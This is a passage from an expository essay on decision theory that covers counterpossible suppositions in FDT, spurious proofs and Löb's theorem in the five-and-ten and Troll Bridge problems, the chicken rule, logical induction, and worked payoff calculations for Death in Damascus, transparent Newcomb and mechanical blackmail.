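The agent would have to give not-H a probability of both 1 and 0. This also casts doubt on Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT satisfies a theorem of Joyce's that derives expected-utility reasoning from conditions on an agent's preferences and beliefs. Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes that suppositions leave the agent with coherent probabilities.

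Kocurek presents a shorter version of the problem. If we suppose that "A and not-A" is true, it has probability 1. A combined claim can't be more probable than either of its parts, so A and not-A each have probability 1. But their probabilities should add up to 1.

He replies that the argument rests on confusing the agent's logical vocabulary with the theorist's. Suppose a theorist is describing the beliefs of an intuitionist, a logician who doesn't accept that "A or not-A" is always true. The intuitionist may be less than certain of "A or not-A" in her own sense of "not". The theorist, who uses "not" in the classical sense, can still give probability 1 to A's either holding or not holding. The axioms of probability apply to the theorist's vocabulary. An agent can therefore be certain of her own sentence "A and not-A" while the theorist gives probability 0 to A's both holding and not holding.

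This can be pictured as a list of scenarios, each consisting of sentences in the agent's language. If she supposes that her function returns "one box", she might give 99% of the weight to a scenario that includes "box B is full" and 1% to one that includes "box B is empty". Both scenarios might also include the axioms of arithmetic. The weights add up to 100% whatever sentences the scenarios contain. Step 3 of Schwarz's argument fails because a scenario need not include everything that follows from its sentences.

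This answers the charge of incoherence, but FDT still needs ordinary logic to apply to the boxes. If box B could be both full and empty in the same scenario, the agent couldn't give that scenario a single value. FDT therefore has to relax logic for the function's output while keeping it for the boxes' contents, and Kocurek doesn't yet specify exactly where ordinary logic should stop applying. He understands impossible suppositions as ways of reinterpreting the agent's words, and says that context determines which reinterpretations are reasonable, but he accepts that this leaves part of the problem unsolved. He also suggests that artificial agents might learn by experience which ways of reasoning about counterpossibles earn them the most, although he would prefer a theory of what probabilities they should have.

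### "My algorithm" and "this function"

Kocurek also argues that most agents never need counterpossibles. Suppose the number on the driver's front door is 23. The number on her door could have been even, because she could have lived next door, but 23 could not have been even. The phrase "the number on her door" can refer to different numbers in different possible situations, while "23" always refers to the same one.

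A supposition about an algorithm can be ambiguous in the same way. "The driver's route program, whichever it is, returns 'south' on Tuesday's map" is false but possible, since she could have installed a program that chose scenic roads. "The function defined by these five lines returns 'south' on Tuesday's map" is impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares state FDT in terms of a particular function. Kocurek proposes that an agent instead suppose that her algorithm, whichever it is, returns a certain action. He thinks this is arguably enough to recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem, as FDT does.

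Schwarz had made a similar suggestion. He asked why an agent couldn't just suppose that she was the kind of agent who takes one box in her present situation, since such agents are possible.

According to Kocurek, the two suppositions are equivalent only for an agent who is certain which function she runs and would remain certain even when supposing that it returned something else. Few people know themselves that well, though he mentions possible exceptions, such as someone who has learned her algorithm through years of therapy or invasive brain scans, or a decision theorist who is certain she would follow her favourite theory whatever it recommended. An artificial agent that can read its own source code is a more realistic case, and such agents were part of the reason for developing FDT. Kocurek accepts that FDT may have to deal with counterpossibles directly for these agents.

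Yudkowsky and Soares had already considered and rejected a related way to avoid counterpossibles, in which the agent considers what would happen if she used a different decision function, then imitates the function that does best. They object that the predictor has modelled her actual function. For the prediction to match her action, she would have to imagine the predictor forecasting that her actual function behaves like a different one, which is another counterpossible.

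This objection is less serious for Kocurek's proposal when the predictor has examined the agent. If she had been running a different function, the predictor would have found that function and predicted its output. That scenario is an ordinary possible one with a slightly different past. The same is true if a factory made the agent and her copy from one master program, because a different master program would have changed both.

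A copy with a separate origin is more of a problem. Suppose that aliens have independently built a machine that runs the agent's function, and that the agent and the machine play the game with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the agent had been running a different function, the aliens would still have built the same machine, and it would have made the same move. The agent therefore again compares 2*p* with 2*p* + 1, and she defects. She could avoid this by holding fixed that the two programs match, but she would need a reason to hold that fixed instead of what the aliens built. Under FDT's original rule, both players' moves change because both compute the function. Kocurek's proposal makes the supposition possible, but it may give up the dependence between systems that share only a function.

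Some people may be glad to give up part of that dependence. In a case from Schwarz, a woman knows that having a child would make her miserable, but she would rather be miserable than not exist. She believes her father once faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably have had none, and she would not exist. FDT therefore recommends that she have a child. If she instead supposes only that her own algorithm recommends against it, her father's choice stays the same and she can remain childless. Supposing that FDT itself gives a different output makes selfish copies cooperate across the universe, but it also makes her choose a miserable life because of a decision her father has already made.

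### Letting the source code change

An agent that has read its source code can be certain which function it runs, but that certainty alone doesn't require it to hold the function fixed when it imagines acting differently. Someone who is certain that her coat is blue can still ask what would have happened if she had worn a red one.

Jessica Taylor, who at first favoured counterfactual nonrealism, later applied a similar idea to source code. She imagines a robot that reads its program, A, and then takes action X. Later it runs A on a simulator and confirms that A returns X. The robot considers what would have happened if it had taken action Y. If it still assumes that its program is A, it has to imagine that A returned Y, which is impossible.

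Taylor's solution begins with the robot's policy, which assigns an action to every observation the robot might make. A program can produce only one policy. If the robot's policy had been to take Y after reading A, its program would have been different, perhaps B, and the robot would have read B instead. Taylor concludes that the robot was wrong to change its action while assuming it would still have read the same code.

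This goes further than Kocurek's proposal, because it applies even to an agent that knows its own code. It doesn't require any computation to return something other than what it actually returns. But the robot has to imagine that something it has seen was different, which requires earlier differences too. If the robot had contained program B, its programmers would have written B, and something must have led them to write it. Taylor accepts that the differences eventually go back to other laws of physics, initial conditions or random events, or to the robot's being a different agent in the same universe. On Dorr's account of counterfactuals, too, the universe would have been different all the way back to its beginning.

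One critic argued that the resulting worlds could be too different from the real one to guide a decision. Suppose an agent has often chosen between going left for 10 points and going right for 5, and has learned to go left. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine being a program that goes right despite this experience. The most plausible world with such a program might be one where going right gives 100 points, in which case the agent would go right and actually get 5.

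Taylor replied that the alternative is even stranger. If a program is designed to get as many points as possible and left is obviously better, it is hard to imagine the same program going right, and much easier to imagine that the agent was never that kind of program. She also acknowledged that she hadn't fully worked out the theory and expected it to have a lot in common with EDT.

Taylor's reply makes it plausible that the imagined program would be different, but the critic was worried about the points. In this choice, going right earns 5 points whatever program the agent runs. FDT gets that number by changing the function's output and leaving the payoffs alone, even though the world it describes is mathematically impossible. Taylor's world is possible, but she would still need a rule that keeps the payoff at 5.

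## Proofs about untaken actions and how they mislead

An agent that knows its own program, and the program that governs its surroundings, could try to work out the payoff of each action by proof. Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that does this. It uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express claims about what programs return. Let *A* be the agent's program, and let *E* be the program for its environment, which contains *A* and returns an outcome. The procedure takes a list of outcomes, best first, and a list of actions:

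```
1  for outcome in outcomes:
2      for action in actions:
3          if a proof exists of "if A returns action, then E returns outcome":
4              return action
5  return the first action in the list
```

In the game between two copies, the outcomes are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The procedure starts with 3 and finds no proof that either action leads to it, because the copies always make the same move. It then tries 2, finds a proof that cooperating leads to it, and returns "cooperate". Nobody has to specify where the copies are. If the other copy is written in a different programming language, a proof about *E* can still show that the two programs always agree, so translated copies cause less trouble here than for impossible worlds.

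No ordinary program could always work out whether a proof exists, so Soares and Fallenstein assume an oracle that can. They offer the procedure, which nobody would actually run, as a definition of the best action.

### A program that always returns "Low"

Now let *A* be a single line that returns "Low" whatever happens. *E* gives 3 for "High", 2 for "Med" and 1 for "Low". If we ask the procedure which action would be best for *A*, it should answer "High". But suppose "Med" comes before "High" in its list. It begins with the outcome 3 and looks for a proof that "Med" leads to it. The "if" in line 3 is a material conditional, and so true whenever its first part is false, which allows a very short proof:

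1. *A* returns "Low", so it does not return "Med".
2. Therefore, if *A* returns "Med", then *E* returns 3.

The procedure answers "Med". This proof is spurious, meaning that it validly proves an untaken action has some consequence, but only because the action is provably not taken. The same two steps would prove that "Med" leads to 1, or to any other number. If "High" had come first in the list, the procedure would have given the right answer, but only by luck.

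Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether a program this simple counts as an agent, and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it would count too. If the program isn't an agent, perhaps there is no fact about what would have happened if it had "chosen" something else. But an engineer who is thinking of replacing *A* can still sensibly ask what would happen if she installed a program that returns "Med". *E* would return 2, but the procedure gives 3.

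### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can also mislead itself in this way. In the five-and-ten problem, it may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that looks sensible and takes the $5. The universe is a program *U* that returns 5 if the agent takes $5 and 10 if it takes $10. The agent knows both programs, including its own:

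```
1  search for a long time for proofs of
   "if A returns 5, U returns x; and if A returns 10, U returns y"
2  if a proof turns up in which x is greater than y: return 5
3  otherwise: return 10
```

The search in line 1 succeeds, and the agent takes the $5 even though $10 is worth more. This follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

Löb's theorem is about what a proof system can prove about its own reliability. For any sentence P, a system such as Peano arithmetic can express the claim "if P is provable, then P is true". That sounds like something the system ought to be able to prove for every P. Löb showed that it can do so only when it can already prove P itself. With □ standing for "it is provable that", the theorem is:

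□(□P → P) → □P

So if the system can prove that P's provability implies P, it can prove P.

Let P be the sentence "if *A* returns 5, *U* returns 5; and if *A* returns 10, *U* returns 0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent searches for long enough to find a proof. In P, *x* is 5 and *y* is 0, so the agent returns 5.
3. *U* then returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
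4. The agent does not return 10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
5. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. The proof system can follow steps 1 to 5, so by Löb's theorem P is provable.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Each of these steps is valid, and P is true. The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking it would yield nothing, and the proof is sound because the agent rejects the $10. Demski and Garrabrant point out that more thinking or learning won't correct the error.

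In the comments on *Decision theory*, a 2018 post in which Demski and Garrabrant present the same problem, readers asked why a mirror image of this argument doesn't lead the agent to the $10. Demski answered that the asymmetry comes from the agent's code, which makes it take the $5 if it finds a certain kind of proof and the $10 only if it finds none. One reader, Eigil Rischel, worked out that the mirror argument fails because the agent would have to show in advance that no such proof will turn up. That requires assuming that the proof system is consistent, and a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If the programmer had swapped the two bills in lines 2 and 3, the agent would have taken the $10 for equally bad reasons.

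An agent that looked for any proof comparing the two bills, starting with the shortest, would take the $10 here, because it is easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But Demski and Garrabrant note that spurious proofs can be short too, and that they hardly get longer when the universe becomes more complicated. If someone replaced *U* with a program that gave the same results but was much harder to analyse, the ordinary proof would get longer, and the agent might find a spurious one first.

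### When the procedure examines itself

Soares and Fallenstein's procedure does better than this agent when *A* is the procedure itself. Suppose it faces the two bills, with outcomes 10, 5 and 0 and with "$5" first in its list of actions. It first looks for a proof that taking the $5 leads to 10. Since the $5 bill is worth 5, such a proof could exist only if it were provable that the procedure doesn't take the $5. But if the procedure found the proof, it would take the $5, and Peano arithmetic would have proved something false. Assuming that Peano arithmetic proves only truths, there is no such proof. The procedure moves on to the $10, proves from the bill's actual value that taking it leads to 10, and takes it.

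In general, if it were provable that the procedure doesn't take some action, it would also be provable that this action leads to the best outcome on the list. The procedure would then have to take either that action, which is a contradiction, or another action that provably leads to the best outcome. In the second case it would still get the best outcome, because an action it really takes has the consequences the procedure proved.

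The procedure is as deterministic as the route program, so taking the $5 was impossible. But Peano arithmetic, the system the agent reasons in, cannot prove this, because the argument above assumes that Peano arithmetic proves only truths, and it can't establish that about itself.

This success doesn't extend to other programs, as the one-line program shows, and Soares and Fallenstein find that troubling. The procedure also needs a proof that some action leads to a good outcome. Such a proof may not exist if the environment involves chance, or if other agents are searching for proofs about what the procedure will do.

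### Playing chicken with the universe

Another repair makes the agent explicitly defy proofs that it won't take an action. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) describes this repair and credits the idea partly to Vladimir Nesov. The agent first checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action. If it can, it takes that action immediately. Otherwise it finds a provable payoff for each action and takes the action with the highest one. People call this the chicken rule, after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

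Slepnev shows that an agent with the chicken rule takes one box in a version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. The code of the universe is enough to prove that taking one box leads to $1,000,000 and taking two leads to $1,000. Suppose the agent could also prove that taking one box leads to $42. Both claims about one box can be true only if the agent doesn't take one box, so the agent could prove that it doesn't. The chicken rule would then make it take one box, and the proof system would have proved a falsehood. If the system is sound, this can't happen, so the agent finds only the two correct payoffs and takes one box.

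As long as the system is sound, the agent never has to carry out its threat. The rule's effect comes entirely from what the agent would do in a situation that can't arise.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, found that something like the chicken rule is unavoidable for a class of agents that use an oracle and check the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed order, recording the first one for which a proof exists. Suppose the first payoff such an agent checks is $5 for taking the $5 bill and $0 for taking the $10 bill. If it were provable that the agent won't take the $10, then "taking the $10 yields $0" would be provable too, so the agent would record $0 for the $10 and take the $5. Thus, if it is provable that the agent won't take the $10, it won't. By Löb's theorem, it is then provable that the agent won't take the $10, so the agent takes the $5 because of the order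 in which it checks payoffs.

Benson-Tilsen proved that only one kind of search order guarantees the best payoff in every universe of the type he considered. For each action, the agent must start its search with a payoff at least as high as any possible payoff. This has the same effect as the chicken rule, since any action that the agent provably won't take would get the top score, giving the agent a reason to take it.

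He was still unhappy with the rule, because the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its program would keep the rule. And the rule is hard to adapt to agents that work with probabilities. Telling such an agent to take any action to which it assigns probability zero may only make that probability infinitely small instead.

### Doubt and experiment

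Real machines can malfunction, so an agent might never be completely sure what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant argue that this doubt often doesn't help. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the whole argument by assuming that it does. An agent that doubts its hardware will also expect that if it takes an unusual action, a circuit is damaged, which was Eve's difficulty in the Cosmic Ray Problem.

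A stronger remedy is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random, which researchers call exploration. An agent that repeatedly faces the two bills will eventually pick up the $10 and find that it is worth $10. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

Some experiments are too dangerous to try, however. Scott Garrabrant pointed out in the comments on the 2018 post that an agent with no reset button will sometimes do something irreversible while exploring, such as shutting itself off. An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploring. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that applies for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its program. If the agent steals something at random, the interviewer may not have been able to foresee it, or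 may see no point in punishing a single anomaly, so the agent learns that stealing is profitable. But if it stole as a matter of policy, the interviewer would see this in the program and wouldn't trust the agent.

### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem that the chicken rule itself causes. An agent wants to cross a river. Crossing safely by the bridge is worth 10, and wading across instead is worth 0. If the agent crosses the bridge for a dumb reason, a troll will blow it up, which is worth −10. In the simplest version, the troll does this only if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Nearly everyone believes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the bridge should be safe.

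The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, and its reasoning goes like this:

1. Suppose it is provable that crossing leads to −10, and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
2. It can prove that wading leads to 0, so it must have crossed because of a proof that crossing leads to something better than −10.
3. Peano arithmetic has then proved two different payoffs for an action that the agent actually takes, so it is inconsistent.
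4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing leads to −10.

So if it is provable that crossing leads to −10, then crossing leads to −10. By Löb's theorem, it is then provable that crossing leads to −10, so the agent does not cross the bridge.

Demski doesn't object to the agent's decision not to cross. An agent that acts only on proof can't prove that its own logic is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe. But the agent's certainty that the bridge would have exploded seems wrong, because it is reasoning as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

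A version with probabilities leads to a plainly bad decision. This agent takes any action to which it gives probability zero, which is the chicken rule again, and otherwise chooses by expected value. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose the explosion would cost the agent just 0.000001, and that it thinks there is a 1% chance that it would cross for the dumb reason. A sensible estimate of the value of crossing is then:

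0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.000001 ≈ 9.9

But the agent can go through a similar argument with Löb's theorem. It becomes certain that crossing would set off the explosion, so it values crossing at −0.000001 and wades through the stream instead. The argument doesn't depend on the size of the risk. Forcing the agent to explore doesn't help, because crossing at random also counts as crossing for a dumb reason, and the troll can punish that too.

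Demski compares this agent to an EDT agent in the smoking lesion problem. This agent avoids crossing because crossing would be a sign of faulty logic, just as the EDT agent avoids smoking because smoking would be a sign of the lesion.

One commenter thought the reasoning was sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It would then have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski agreed that the reasoning isn't obviously pathological, but answered with an example from chess. A player considering a strange move shouldn't begin by assuming that she would have to be mad to make it and would therefore play the rest of the game badly. She needs to work out where the move leads before she can judge whether it is mad.

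Demski's point about chess seems right, and it applies equally to the $10 bill. But a designer needs the chicken rule or something like it to keep spurious proofs from leading an agent to reject good actions in very simple situations, and a troll can exploit that rule. Demski considers the danger from spurious proofs much more common, and suggests that Troll Bridge may be too hard.

### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

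Ordinary probability theory gives probability 1 to every logical truth. Demski and Garrabrant observe that an ideal reasoner who knew her own program would therefore know what she was going to do. A theory of logical uncertainty instead describes a reasoner who knows the rules of mathematics but hasn't worked out all their consequences.

The best-known theory of this kind is logical induction, which Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016. It models a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a mathematical sentence pays $1 if the sentence turns out to be true. The prices must ensure that no trading strategy that a computer could run efficiently can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, someone who hasn't calculated a remote digit of pi should price "this digit is 7" at about 10 cents. If she kept pricing such shares at 20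 cents, a trader who had noticed that sevens turn up about a tenth of the time could keep selling them to her at a profit.

An agent that reasons this way can be unsure what its own program will return. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.3 to taking the $10 bill. It can prove that the bill is worth $10, so it also assigns about 0.3 to taking the bill and receiving $10. Its probability of receiving $10, given that it takes the bill, is then about 0.3 / 0.3 = 1. The calculation no longer uses the material conditional, so it no longer depends on the spurious proof.

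The difficulty returns as the agent learns about itself. If its probability of taking the $10 falls to one in a million, an error of one in a million in its prices can change the answer completely, and if the probability falls to zero, the ratio is undefined. Demski also states, without giving the proof, that logical induction doesn't get agents across Troll Bridge. An agent that explores might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it discovers the argument from Löb's theorem and stops crossing.

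Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer take a different approach in their theory of bounded inductive rationality. Their agent faces a long series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option and estimates the reward for that option alone. Each decision also comes with competing hypotheses, each with a recommended option and a promised reward. If the rewards promised under a hypothesis keep exceeding the agent's own estimates, the agent has to keep testing that hypothesis by taking the recommended options, and may reject it only if the actual rewards fall short of those promised. The agent's estimates also mustn't be too high on average.

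Suppose such an agent has been taking the $5 every time. If a hypothesis recommends the $10 and promises a reward of $10, that is more than the agent's estimate of $5, so the agent has to test the hypothesis, and it gets the $10. A proof that the $10 would have yielded nothing can't keep the agent taking the $5, because only tests count against a hypothesis. But this solution requires many similar decisions, and the tests are a form of exploration. It therefore seems to have the same problems with irreversible actions and with the security guard, and it offers little guidance to an agent that will face a choice only once.

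More recent work examines whether an agent that models itself would want to remain the kind of agent it is. Löb's theorem was an obstacle here too. An agent that acts only on proof might want to prove that a future version of itself will act well. To do so, it would have to trust whatever that version proves, but the theorem prevents a system from endorsing its own proofs in general. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports Stuart Armstrong's observation that agents who reason with probabilities escape this obstacle. It sketches positive results for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory, including a theorem that such an agent never strictly prefers modifying itself to the best action that leaves it unchanged. *Tiling Without Omniscience* aims to extend this theorem to agents with limited computing power by combining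 logical induction with bounded inductive rationality.

These results are relevant to Benson-Tilsen's worry that an agent might delete part of its own decision procedure. They don't solve the problem of the untaken bill, because the theorem compares expected utilities given each action, so it assumes that the agent has sensible expectations about actions it will not take.

### Where the fault lies

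Once the agent has settled on the $5, taking the $10 is impossible. "If *A* returns 10, *U* returns 10" and "if *A* returns 10, *U* returns 0" are then both true and provable. The agent needs the first sentence to choose well, so considering the impossible action can't be its mistake. Its mistake is reading "if I take the $10" as a material conditional, which makes the second sentence also true.

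People rarely make this mistake, although they can also have odd ideas about actions they won't take. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might say that she would have to be blind to take the $5. As Demski and Garrabrant note, this does her no harm, because her absurd idea is about the worse option, while the agent's is about the better one.

Commenters on Slepnev's essay suggested ways to sort good conditionals from silly ones. One was to call a conditional silly if the easiest way to prove it is to disprove its "if" clause. Slepnev replied that he could defeat this test by adjusting the proof system to make some proofs longer than others. Eisenstat's bridge problem was originally a counterexample to a theory based on proof length. Another suggestion was to trust a conditional that follows from the universe's code without any facts about the agent. This works for the two bills, but an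 agent's description of the world doesn't always mark which part is the agent, and the agent has to reason about its own program to recognise a disguised copy of itself.

Ian Televan, commenting on the 2018 post, argued that the agent in the five-and-ten problem makes no mistake, because nobody programmed it to maximise money. It was told to return 5 if it found a certain kind of proof, and it did. Demski replied that the agent is still badly designed, and that someone had seriously proposed a design much like it. Televan said that he is "selectively blind to certain details" when he imagines an action he wouldn't take. Demski accepted this and said that the problem is to specify the right kind of blindness.

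Slepnev's agent uses material conditionals throughout and still takes the million, but only because the chicken rule keeps it from proving that an "if" clause is false. One could blame the agent's self-knowledge rather than the conditional, but an agent that has to avoid certain truths about itself to use a conditional safely is probably using the wrong one.

Demski's own explanation, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, is broader. He traces the problem to the idea that an agent should reason about an action as it would about new information. Proof-based agents do this by adding the action to their axioms, and EDT agents do it by conditioning on the action, so both fail at the bridge. Replacing the material conditional with a conditional probability would therefore not be enough to fix this.

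Demski doesn't want to abandon conditional probabilities altogether, because he thinks an agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. He proposes that the two should agree in situations that really arise but may differ inside a hypothetical. At the bridge, the agent could suppose that crossing provably leads to −10 and still expect, counterfactually, that crossing would be worth 10. It would then cross for a good reason even in that hypothetical, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. The argument from Löb's theorem would fail, and with no proof that crossing is bad, the conditional expectation could be 10 as well. When he proposed this, Demski had not yet constructed such a theory, which would have to let an agent act, inside a hypothetical, against something it had proved there.

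## Imagining a failed prediction or a different observation

CDT and FDT both construct hypotheticals by intervention, so neither treats an untaken action as evidence about the world. But when a predictor is involved, both theories have agents imagine things they know to be false. A CDT agent imagines that the predictor was wrong, and an FDT agent may imagine seeing something different from what she actually sees. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that both kinds of hypothetical contain impossibilities, but argue that FDT's kind makes agents richer.

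### An appointment with Death

Soares defended impossible hypotheticals in response to a complaint from a correspondent, who had in mind a version of Death in Damascus, a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper popularised in 1978. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the world is deterministic, and Death keeps an appointment book of people, days and places, which he fills in by perfectly predicting where each person will be. A woman meets Death in Damascus, and he tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, which costs $1,000. If she and Death are in the same city tomorrow, she dies. Otherwise she survives, which she values at $1,000,000.

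She will die wherever she goes, so she might as well stay and save the $1,000. CDT makes the choice much harder. Let *d* be her credence that the book says Damascus. Nothing she does now can alter the book, so a CDT agent uses the same *d* in both hypotheticals:

EU(stay) = (1 − *d*) × $1,000,000

EU(flee) = *d* × $1,000,000 − $1,000

In both lines, the million comes from a situation in which Death has gone to the wrong city.

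Suppose she starts out 90% sure that she will stay. Death predicts perfectly, so she is also 90% sure that the book says Damascus. Staying is then worth $100,000 and fleeing $899,000, which is a reason to flee. But as she grows more confident that she will flee, she also grows more confident that Death will be in Aleppo, and staying starts to look better. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper that defends FDT, describes James Joyce's way out of this loop. She shifts her confidence gradually towards whichever city looks better, until neither does:

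(1 − *d*) × 1,000,000 = *d* × 1,000,000 − 1,000

1,001,000 = 2,000,000*d*

*d* = 0.5005

She ends up 50.05% confident that she will stay. At that point, staying is worth 0.4995 × $1,000,000 = $499,500, and fleeing is worth 0.5005 × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which is also $499,500. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $500,500, which is what fleeing would be worth if it cost nothing.)

Causal decision theorists disagree about what she should do next. Joyce permits either city, while Frank Arntzenius thinks CDT tells her only what to believe. She could let a pseudorandom generator choose, but Death has foreseen its output too, and nearly half of the agents who choose this way will spend $1,000 to die in Aleppo.

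### A coin that Death cannot predict

Arif Ahmed, who devised Suzie's bet, used a similar problem in 2014 to make CDT's advice look worse. Suppose someone offers to sell the agent a truly random coin for $1, so the world is no longer completely deterministic. If she buys it, she will stay on heads and flee on tails. Death can foresee that she will toss the coin but can only guess how it will land. Buying the coin therefore raises her chance of surviving from zero to one half.

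In CDT's hypotheticals, the coin is worth the average of the two cities, minus its price:

½ × (1 − *d*) × $1,000,000 + ½ × (*d* × $1,000,000 − $1,000) − $1 = $499,499

The terms with *d* cancel out. An average can't be higher than both of the numbers it comes from, so at least one city always looks at least $1 better than the coin. At the balance point, both cities look exactly $1 better. She therefore doesn't spend her dollar on the coin, and she dies.

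Yudkowsky and Soares point out that, if asked, she would say that Death will find her in either city and that the coin would give her a 50% chance of escaping. But CDT has her choose using different probabilities, which treat Death's location as unrelated to her choice.

An FDT agent instead supposes that her decision function returns "stay", "flee" or "toss the coin", and that Death's book changes to match. Staying is then worth nothing, fleeing is worth −$1,000, and the coin is worth $499,499. She buys the coin if she can and otherwise stays in Damascus. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, this reasoning requires only that the entries in Death's book reliably depend on what she decides, not that Death run a copy of her program.

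### The causal theorist's defence

Gibbard and Harper attributed the instability to the woman's situation. Any reason she has to think she will go to Aleppo is also a reason to think she would live longer in Damascus, and vice versa. If Death finds her in Aleppo, a causal theorist can say that she would have survived by staying in Damascus, because Death would still have been in Aleppo.

This also suggests a defence of refusing the coin. If the book lists Damascus, going to Aleppo would save her for certain, while the coin would save her only half the time. If it lists Aleppo, the same is true of staying in Damascus. Either way, one of the cities is a better choice than the coin. But she can't tell which, and only the coin lets her pick a city independently of Death's prediction, because he has already foreseen the result of any other method she might use.

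Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, denies that CDT has agents imagine logical impossibilities. Yudkowsky and Soares had claimed that a CDT agent imagines her body taking one box while her decision function still returns "two boxes". Schwarz replies that when we ask what would happen if she took one box, we imagine her function returning "one box" too. The only oddity in the hypothetical is then a mistaken forecast, which is possible. This answer is convincing if the predictor judged her by her character or her past, but less so if he ran an exact copy of her program, because we would then have to imagine that the copy malfunctioned.

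Even imagining a mistaken forecast can lead an agent to make a costly choice when she knows that the forecaster is never wrong. *Cheating Death in Damascus* shows this with another case, Death on Olympus, and the result holds however the agent resolves her indecision between the two cities. She can now travel to Aleppo for free or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Surviving is worth $1,000, but if she dies on Olympus she gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501.

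| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Each city does better than Olympus wherever Death is, so a CDT agent never climbs the mountain. She may waver between Aleppo and Damascus, because the surer she is of going to one, the better the other looks, but she dies in one of them with nothing. Agents who follow EDT or FDT also die, but they die on Olympus with $500 more. A causal theorist who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem has already accepted results like this one, so the case is most likely to sway people who were undecided.

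### Two full boxes

FDT's odd hypotheticals appear when the agent can see what the predictor did. In the transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Drescher, both boxes are transparent. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box after seeing it full. Suppose she is right 99% of the time and the agent sees the million in box B.

CDT and EDT agents treat the full box as settled, so they take both boxes, which is worth $1,001,000, rather than one, which is worth $1,000,000. An FDT agent instead uses what she sees to pick which output of her decision function to vary, namely the one for the input "box B is full". The predictor's forecast depends on that output, so varying it also varies what she is likely to see.

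Let *q* be the chance that she would take both boxes if she saw box B empty. If she supposes that her function returns "one box" on seeing it full, the predictor fills the box 99% of the time and mistakenly leaves it empty 1% of the time:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × *q* × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10*q*

If she supposes that it returns "two boxes", box B is full only when the predictor makes a mistake:

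0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × *q* × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990*q*

The original paper has a misprint in the second sum. The second figure can't exceed $11,000, so she takes only box B and leaves $1,000 that she can see.

Yudkowsky and Soares give several arguments for this choice. If CDT or EDT agents knew in advance that they would face the problem, they would bind themselves to take one box. An EDT agent would even pay for a blindfold, because she expects to do worse if she sees the money. The problem also has the same structure as one from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a driver finds a traveler dying in the desert. The driver will take the traveler to the city only if she expects to be paid $1,000 once they arrive. She can't enforce payment, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. The rescue corresponds to the million, and keeping the $1,000 corresponds to taking the second box.

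Many people would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker but take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this difference to how the stories are told, though they also note that cheating someone who saved your life seems immoral. If gratitude explains the difference, people's willingness to pay the driver gives little support to one-boxing.

### Refusing to pay

In the mechanical blackmail problem, a blackmailer has written a program that, if run, will publish a secret damaging to both her and the agent. Publication would cost the agent $1,000,000, and once the program is running, only a $1,000 payment from the agent can stop it. The blackmailer predicts the agent's choice perfectly and runs the program only if she expects the agent to pay.

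CDT and EDT agents pay once they receive the blackmail letter, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows this and targets them. An FDT agent supposes that her decision function returns "refuse" when she receives a letter. In that hypothetical, no letter arrives, so she refuses, and the blackmailer leaves her alone.

Suppose instead that the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, and sends a letter to a fraction *e* of the people who would refuse. People who would pay always get a letter and lose $1,000. People who would refuse lose an average of *e* × $1,000,000. The two policies cost the same when

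*e* = 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001

So an FDT agent refuses if the error rate is below 0.1% and pays if it is higher. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of 0.09%, at which refusing costs $900 on average. They also say the agent would pay at 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110, so they may have meant 0.11%, which gives $1,100.

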